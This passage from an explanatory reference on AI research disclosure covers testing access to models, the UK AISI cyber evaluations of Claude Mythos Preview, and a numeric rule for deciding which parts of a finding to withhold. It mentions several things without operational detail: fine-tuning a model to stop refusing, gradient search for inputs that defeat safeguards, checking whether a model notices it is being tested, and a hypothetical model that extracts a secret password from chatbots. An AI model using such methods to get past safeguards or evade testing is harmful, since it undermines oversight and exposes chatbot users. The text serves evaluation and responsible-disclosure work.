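By September, before the code came out in November, the Chinese company Baidu and the American start-up Chai Discovery had released models based largely on the published description. Within days of the November release, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released another, Boltz-1, which companies could use freely. Well-funded specialists had been able to follow the outline in *Nature* in about four months, so the missing code delayed them only briefly, but ordinary laboratories had to wait for someone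 else's version. The new models made the original claims more believable, but nobody could use them to find a mistake in AlphaFold 3's own code.

### What testers can learn when the weights stay private

A developer who withholds the weights can still let outsiders test the model. In *black-box testing*, one clear success confirms that the model can do something, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the tester may have asked badly or the model may have refused. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that these tests don't depend on how a system works inside, so auditors can apply them to very different systems. The results describe the public product only if it has the same version and settings as the model tested.

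With *fine-tuning access*, a tester supplies examples and the developer trains a copy of the model on them, without handing over the weights. Suppose a company claims that its model lacks the knowledge needed to make a certain poison, and the model refuses every question about it. A tester could have the copy trained to stop refusing and then ask again. If the copy now gives a competent answer, the original model had the knowledge. If it still fails, the company's claim is more believable, though other training might have worked better. Testers can also use this access to check a claim that the model's safeguards would survive if someone stole the weights and retrained it.

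*Full inspection* lets the tester work with the weights directly. She can calculate how each small change to a question would alter the answer and use this to search for a question that defeats the safeguards, which is usually much faster than guessing. She can also look inside the model for signs that it detects when it is being tested. Casper and colleagues argue that such methods allow a stronger audit than questions alone. But researchers only partly understand these models, so an inspection that finds no problems doesn't rule them out.

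| Access | A claim it can test well | A claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box testing | The model can do a particular task | The model can't do it |
| Fine-tuning access | The model lacks an ability and isn't just refusing to use it | No other training would bring the ability out |
| Full inspection | The safeguards resist someone who has the weights | The developer trained the model as it says it did |
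| Training data, code and internal records | The developer trained the model as it says it did | The model behaves safely in use |

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Level 1 gives black-box access and minimal information, level 2 gives a partial view of the internals and substantial information, and level 3 gives full access and comprehensive information. They suggest that level 3 may suit a model that is suddenly much more capable than its predecessors, or one whose release depends on the results.

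Most outside testers are near the bottom of this scale. Brundage and colleagues report that access to model internals, training data and source code is very limited, and that outside testers often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. They want testers to at least be able to change settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers. A model that fails a task with little reasoning may succeed with more.

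### The British tests of Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, most people could not test the company's claims because they had no access to the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) could, because it had received early access. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that AISI had been giving AI models the same kinds of tests since 2023, so it could compare the model with earlier ones.

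The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. AISI also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it took over the whole network in three of ten attempts.

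The simulated company had nobody defending its network and no security monitoring. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI therefore could not tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The result supports the claim that Mythos Preview could sometimes take over a weakly defended network without human help, which is narrower than some of the claims in the publicity.

In May AISI tested a newer version. It completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, if the two versions were equally good at the first simulation, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. Its success on the second simulation is better evidence of improvement.

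AISI also uses its tests to estimate how fast AI models are improving at cyberattacks. In November 2025 it estimated that their abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the faster estimate predicted, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

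Someone without access to Mythos Preview can check the arithmetic in these results but can't repeat the tests. She has to take several things on trust:

- AISI counted the successes correctly and reported every attempt.
- The practice networks resembled real ones closely enough for the results to matter.
- Anthropic gave AISI the same version that it gave its customers, with the same abilities.
- AISI was free to publish results that Anthropic disliked.

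She has some reasons to trust AISI. It doesn't sell AI models, and it published the limits of its tests along with the scores. It also tests models that other researchers can use, such as GPT-5.5, so they can compare its judgement of them with their own experience. But AISI can't test a restricted model without the company's cooperation.

The name "Claude Mythos Preview" covered at least two versions within about a month, so a reader who saw only the April score would have underestimated the May version. AISI could identify the version it tested by publishing a hash of the weights, if Anthropic allowed it to compute one. Eventually, a zero-knowledge proof might also show that a score came from those weights.

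### Weights without the training data or code

Many developers do the opposite and release a model's weights but not the data or code they used to train it. Outsiders can then run the model, retrain it, and keep the exact version they studied. Salunkhe and colleagues ran three of their four agents on downloaded weights, so another team can use the same three models years from now. They reached the fourth, Muse Spark 1.2, through a service that Meta controls, so a later team can use it only while Meta keeps that version running.

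Those three downloaded models all came out after the papers they had to reproduce, so they may have learned the authors' code during training and reproduced some results from memory. Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't settle this with the weights alone. Without the training data, they could only warn readers about it. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* addressed a similar problem by comparing papers published before and after each model's training ended. That comparison can show whether memory is likely to matter, but not what the model had read.

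Without the data and code, outsiders also struggle to explain why a model behaves as it does. If a model favours one political party, a tester with the weights can measure the bias and perhaps reduce it. But she would need the developer's records to find out whether the bias came from the original text, a later stage of training or a deliberate choice. Gundersen and colleagues make this point about research on large language models in general, and warn that such research may be almost impossible to reproduce independently.

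Released weights may not match the paper they come with. In 38 of the 400 attempts in the RECLAIM study, an agent measured the wrong file or model from the authors' release. This was often the agent's mistake, but for seven papers the released files gave a setting that differed from the paper's. Someone with the training code could look up which setting the authors used.

A developer can close a website or refuse an application for access, as Google could with AlphaFold 3, but can't take back weights after releasing them. Anyone who has copied them can remove the safeguards by retraining the model on their own computer. The developer can still release the training data and code later if she decides they are safe to share.

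## How to choose what to withhold

An author can't take back published model weights, but withholding them may leave an error undiscovered for months. She has to weigh these two risks for each part of her finding, usually knowing only roughly how large each one is. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list the questions that determine whether a publication gives more help to people who would misuse it or to those who would defend against them.

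### Who gains from a publication

*Counterfactual possession* means that a would-be misuser would get the knowledge even if the author didn't publish it, perhaps by discovering it himself or hearing it from another misuser. Withholding it then achieves little. To use a published paper, he also has to understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, so a paper that contains everything he needs is more dangerous than one that still requires a laboratory and two years of work.

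The same questions apply to defenders, who gain little from a warning if they already knew of the danger and nothing from a technical insight they can't apply. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people would start working on a defence after reading the paper, whether a good defence is possible, and how much it would cost to spread. For example, a website's owner can fix it for every visitor at once, but new door locks have to be fitted one building at a time.

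Publication therefore most helps people skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it. At the fair, an acoustics professor who had already thought of recording the boxes learns nothing from the group's paper, and a customer who can't program can't do much with it. The paper makes the most difference to a student who can follow the method but would never have had the idea.

Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each part of a finding. A deep insight helps very capable people who nearly reached it themselves. Code matters more to less skilled people, because experts can write their own from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model. Withholding GPT-2's weights did not stop the two students who rebuilt it, but it would have stopped a fraudster without their skill or computing budget.

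An author should consider the whole range of likely misusers. Many of them have less talent and computing power than a hostile government, so withholding details may hinder them even if the government could do the work anyway.

### Why the rules for software flaws may not fit

Computer security researchers customarily give a software maker time to fix a flaw before they publish it. Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute drew on this custom. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who rebuilt the model, criticised OpenAI's delay of several months, noting that delays for software flaws are often only about a month.

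The custom often works for software because the maker can write a fix in weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, computers install it automatically, and other people are likely to find the same flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers can't assume any of this. For example, criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a software update can't change.

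A similar dispute arose over locks in 2003, when a computer security researcher published a weakness in the systems that let one master key open every door in a building. He acknowledged that the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although he had followed the customs of his own field.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They support this with argument and examples rather than a count of cases. They also leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so their framework isn't enough on its own to decide what to withhold.

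Even software repairs can be slow, as the small share of patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard suggests.

### The case for openness

In 2019 Rowan Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and published the code. They argued that defenders needed such a model to study and to train detectors on, and that people who wanted to misuse one could easily build it themselves. Richard Socher of Salesforce also argued that researchers need access to such tools to guard against them.

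More recently, Craig Gidney objected to keeping Google's quantum circuits secret, and Trail of Bits also questioned the secrecy. But neither showed that publishing the circuits in March would have made anyone repair their cryptography sooner.

The botulinum toxin case is better evidence that openness can speed up defence, because government scientists needed the strain to correct the claim that no antitoxin worked. An author who chooses the recipients herself can also leave out a researcher who could find her mistake, because she has never heard of him or considers him a nuisance.

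The argument for openness is weaker when defenders have the information but can't act on it quickly. Grover's makers found that their detector could filter out many of the articles Grover generated, but the ones that got through were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many new examples. Someone who wants to spread fake articles could use a public detector in the same way to select the ones it misses.

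### A rough comparison

An author can turn some of these questions into numbers. The comparison below is this reference's own simplification and does not come from Shevlane and Dafoe. It uses five quantities:

- *t* is the number of months the withheld part stays unknown elsewhere.
- *h* is the harm that withholding it avoids each month.
- *p* is the chance that the finding is wrong.
- *d* is the drop in the chance that outsiders catch the error when they don't have that part.
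- *L* is the cost of acting on the error.

The comparison favours withholding when

t × h > p × d × L

The left side is the harm avoided, and the right side is the average cost of errors that outsiders miss because the part is withheld. The author has to measure *h* and *L* in the same units, such as thousands of pounds.

Suppose *p* is 0.2, *d* is 0.5 and *L* is 100. Out of 100 such findings, 20 would be wrong, and withholding would cause outsiders to miss 10 errors they would otherwise have caught. With a loss of 100 from each missed error, the average loss is 10 per finding. Suppose also that *h* is 3. If the secret lasts two months, as Google's did, withholding avoids harm worth 6. That is less than 10, so the author should publish. If it lasts 12 months, withholding avoids harm worth 36, so she should withhold. The harm avoided equals the average loss if the secret lasts a little over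 three months.

### What the comparison leaves out

The comparison leaves out defensive work that the missing part would have made possible. If defenders who had it could prevent 2.5 units of harm a month, withholding would avoid a net 0.5 units a month, or 6 over 12 months. That changes the decision from withholding to publishing. Infectious disease experts raised a similar concern that new US limits on funding for risky biological research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

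It also adds up harm without accounting for who suffers it. If an author shares the withheld part with five large companies, those companies can protect their customers, but a charity that runs its own chatbot remains exposed. Withholding may still cause less total harm, but the charity had no say in the choice.

Every term is a guess, and a plausible change in one can reverse the answer. If *L* were 400 instead of 100, the right side would be 40, and withholding would not be justified even if the secret lasted 12 months. The comparison also treats the harm from an error as a fixed amount, although it usually grows while people act on the error.

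The guesses about monthly harm and how long the secret will last can also be connected. A very useful attack may attract many people who try to rebuild it, so the most harmful secrets may be the shortest-lived. Suppose an author thinks it equally likely that her finding would cause 5 units of harm a month and stay secret for two months, or cause 1 unit a month and stay secret for 12. Withholding it would avoid 10 units in the first case and 12 in the second, an average of 11. If she instead multiplied the average monthly harm (3) by the average number of months (7), she would get 21, nearly twice the right answer.

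### Whether to count a rival's plans

Authors often defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing, which would make *t* short in the comparison. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that authors should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Suppose two groups have the same finding, with the numbers used above. Each expects the other to publish within two months, so each weighs a benefit of 6 from withholding against a loss of 10, and publishes. If both had withheld, the secret would have lasted 12 months and the benefit would have been 36. Each group was right about the other only because both reasoned this way.

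The objection is that one author can't decide for the field. An outsider may publish anyway, as happened to Google, so an author who assumes that everyone will cooperate may give up outside checking for very little safety. She can calculate *t* with and without cooperation. If the answers differ, it helps to contact the other groups, or ask a journal or funder to do it, before anyone publishes. If they won't agree to wait, she has to use the shorter time.

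### One finding, part by part

Suppose a university group trains an AI model to write messages that get past the safeguards of commercial chatbots. To keep the test harmless, the group gives each chatbot a made-up password and an instruction never to reveal it. The attacking model obtains the password in 160 of 200 conversations with five companies' chatbots. The group privately informs the companies, which expect to need three months to strengthen their safeguards.

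The finding could be wrong. For example, the scoring script might count "I can't tell you the password" as a success because it contains the word "password". The companies would then spend months on the wrong fix. The group again sets *p* at 0.2 and *L* at 100.

Each row of the table shows the effect of publishing one more part, assuming the parts above it are already public. Here *d* is how much that part adds to the chance that outsiders catch an error. The group counts no more than three months for any part, because the attack should stop working once the companies have finished.

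| Part | t | h | Harm avoided by withholding (t × h) | d | Cost of missed errors (p × d × L) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and result | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | Publish |
| Written method | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 6 | Publish |
| Graded conversations, with the attacking messages removed | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4 | Publish |
| Weights and training code | 3 | 4 | 12 | 0.1 | 2 | Withhold |

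The group should withhold the weights and training code. Anyone with the weights could attack a chatbot on the day of release, but the weights would do little to help a reader find the scoring mistake. A reader could find it almost immediately in the graded conversations, which would hardly help misusers once the attacking messages are removed.

The training code is in the same row as the weights because releasing either would undermine the secrecy of the other. Suppose outsiders would need four months to train a copy from the written method, but only one month with the code. If the code were released, withholding the weights would stop protecting against misuse after the first month. The release would allow two extra months of harm at 4 units a month, a total of 8, and would add very little to outside checking.

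If the group had only asked whether to publish or not, it would have compared the column totals, 16.3 and 14, and slightly favoured keeping everything secret, for a net benefit of 2.3. Withholding only the last row avoids harm worth 12 and gives up benefits worth 2, for a net benefit of 10.

The decision about the weights is fairly safe, because it would change only if the group had overestimated their harm sixfold. The decision about the written method is less certain, and if the method would cause more than 2 units of harm a month, the group should delay it for three months as well. The group can also let a few outside testers use the attacking model on the group's server, which recovers some of the lost checking without giving anyone the weights.

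### Who should decide

The group could make these calculations honestly and still be biased. An academic's career benefits from publishing, so she may underestimate *h*. A company may overestimate it, because secrecy also keeps competitors away. Both may underestimate *p*, since few people expect their own work to be wrong.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of AI companies, universities and civil society groups, recommends in its white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) that journals and conferences set up a separate review of a paper's risks by experts from several fields. Ordinary reviewers judge whether research is sound, which takes different expertise from judging its consequences. The white paper also warns against relying only on the author's account of the risks. An author who expects an honest account to get her paper rejected has a reason to leave out the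 worst risks.

Outside review also has drawbacks. Partnership on AI acknowledges that reviewers in AI already have too much work, and that slow or unexplained decisions would cause resentment. In the example, all the danger falls within three months, so a committee that took four months to decide would be useless.

The United States has introduced a similar arrangement for dangerous biology. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), approved on 20 July, replaces the 2024 rules on research that could be misused. It bans federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in specified ways and could have serious consequences for society. If a project might fall into that category, a committee at the researcher's institution must assess it. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts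 of interest. An independent national body then reviews the project before the government decides whether to fund it.

The policy is much less strict about publication. If a journal asks authors to identify such research in their cover letters, they must describe their precautions, any limits on information that came with the funding, and the status of the committee's review. The policy says only that journals "should consider" procedures for reviewing these papers, and it doesn't specify which parts an author may publish. The government does not intend the policy to impede publication, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR).

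The policy therefore makes independent review compulsory before risky work receives federal money, but leaves it largely optional when the authors submit a paper. Early review lets a committee change an experiment before anyone does it. But results can surprise researchers, so the committee's early judgement may not fit the finished paper.

### What the author should say publicly

Authors who withhold something should state publicly what it is and why they are withholding it. The group with the attacking model could write: "We have withheld the weights and training code because people could use them against chatbots that companies have not yet repaired. The university's review panel has examined both and will reconsider the decision on 1 March." Readers can then dispute the reason, for instance by showing that the companies have already finished their repairs. They also know who has seen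 the code and when to ask again.

The statement should be specific without describing the attack. Partnership on AI notes that a detailed discussion of possible misuse can give misusers a "roadmap", and suggests that authors show reviewers the full discussion but redact it for publication.

The new US policy requires the national review body to publish an annual report on its recommendations to funding agencies, without information that would endanger security or reveal business secrets. The report will show how the body uses its power, but an annual summary may not help someone who wants to know what is missing from a particular paper.

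### When to look again

The reasons for withholding can change when companies finish repairs, other researchers publish, or a danger turns out to be smaller than it first seemed. If nobody has set a date to reconsider, the secrecy can continue only because no one is responsible for ending it. Partnership on AI warns against treating a risk assessment as a "one-shot" task, since reviewers may miss something serious and wrongly believe they have dealt with every risk.

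The review date should depend on the danger. Under the US policy, institutional committees must re-examine at least once a year the safety plan of each project the government funds after national review. The group with the attacking model should review its decision after three months, when the companies expect to finish. It could then release the training code, but continue to withhold the weights if many smaller organisations still run vulnerable chatbots. If the companies haven't finished, the review panel should ask why before it agrees to an extension, because the group's secrecy may be allowing them to delay.

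When the comparison is close, the author should prefer a step she can undo. She can release a withheld file later, but she can't recall one that people have copied. She can also let outsiders use a model on her server before she lets them download it, and shut off access if something goes wrong. Even an announcement is hard to undo, because rivals then know that the problem can be solved. If the finding reveals a flaw, she should warn the people who can repair it before she tells the public.

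Withholding also has irreversible effects. If doctors choose the wrong treatment because of an error that outsiders couldn't find without the data, publishing the data later won't help the patients they treated. A preference for reversible steps is a reason to begin cautiously, and the review date stops a temporary precaution from becoming permanent.

### Commercial secrecy and safety

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, writes that the company wanted to stop competitors from benefiting from its research. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), authors often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.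 ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers entirely.

These accounts all draw on the same *Financial Times* report, which relied on current and former employees. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field.

The reported reason for the embargo was commercial, and Google DeepMind does not seem to have presented it as a safety measure. But the same review could easily hide information that matters for safety. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's, both of which customers would want to know about. The reviewers had the same employer as the authors, so the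 review did not remove the company's own interest from the decision.

Commercial gain can distort the comparison if a company counts it as harm avoided. In the first worked case, a secret that lasted two months avoided 6 units of harm, which was less than the error cost of 10. Suppose the secret also earned the company 5 units a month. If the company added this to *h*, its total would rise to 2 × 8 = 16, and it would decide to withhold. The company may also leave out much of *L*, because other people often bear the losses from its mistakes.

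Partnership on AI acknowledges that outsiders find it difficult to tell a real safety concern from an effort to protect valuable technology. A company can have both motives at once, as Google DeepMind may have had with AlphaFold 3. Its behaviour still gives readers some evidence:

- A company worried about misuse can show the withheld part to an independent reviewer who doesn't compete with it.
- It can name the event that would end the danger and release the material afterwards.
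- It can publish results that embarrass it but don't help misusers, such as a poor score on a safety test.
- It can explain why selling access to a capability is safe if describing it would be dangerous. There may be a good answer, since a company can monitor its customers but not its readers.

None of these proves a company's motive, but a company that does none of them gives outsiders little reason to accept its safety explanation. Partnership on AI also suggests that authors disclose their funding more explicitly and report any changes their company made to a paper, although it had not worked out how to enforce this. Such a rule would help most with omissions like those reported at Google DeepMind, because readers can't ask about a weak result if they don't know someone removed it.

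Companies may also lose staff if they keep research secret for commercial reasons. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks where researchers work. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, which may have made the laboratory less attractive to people who wanted to do open research. Rivals were also offering very high pay, and some staff disliked the shift from research to products, so we can't tell from the figures how much the publication rules contributed.
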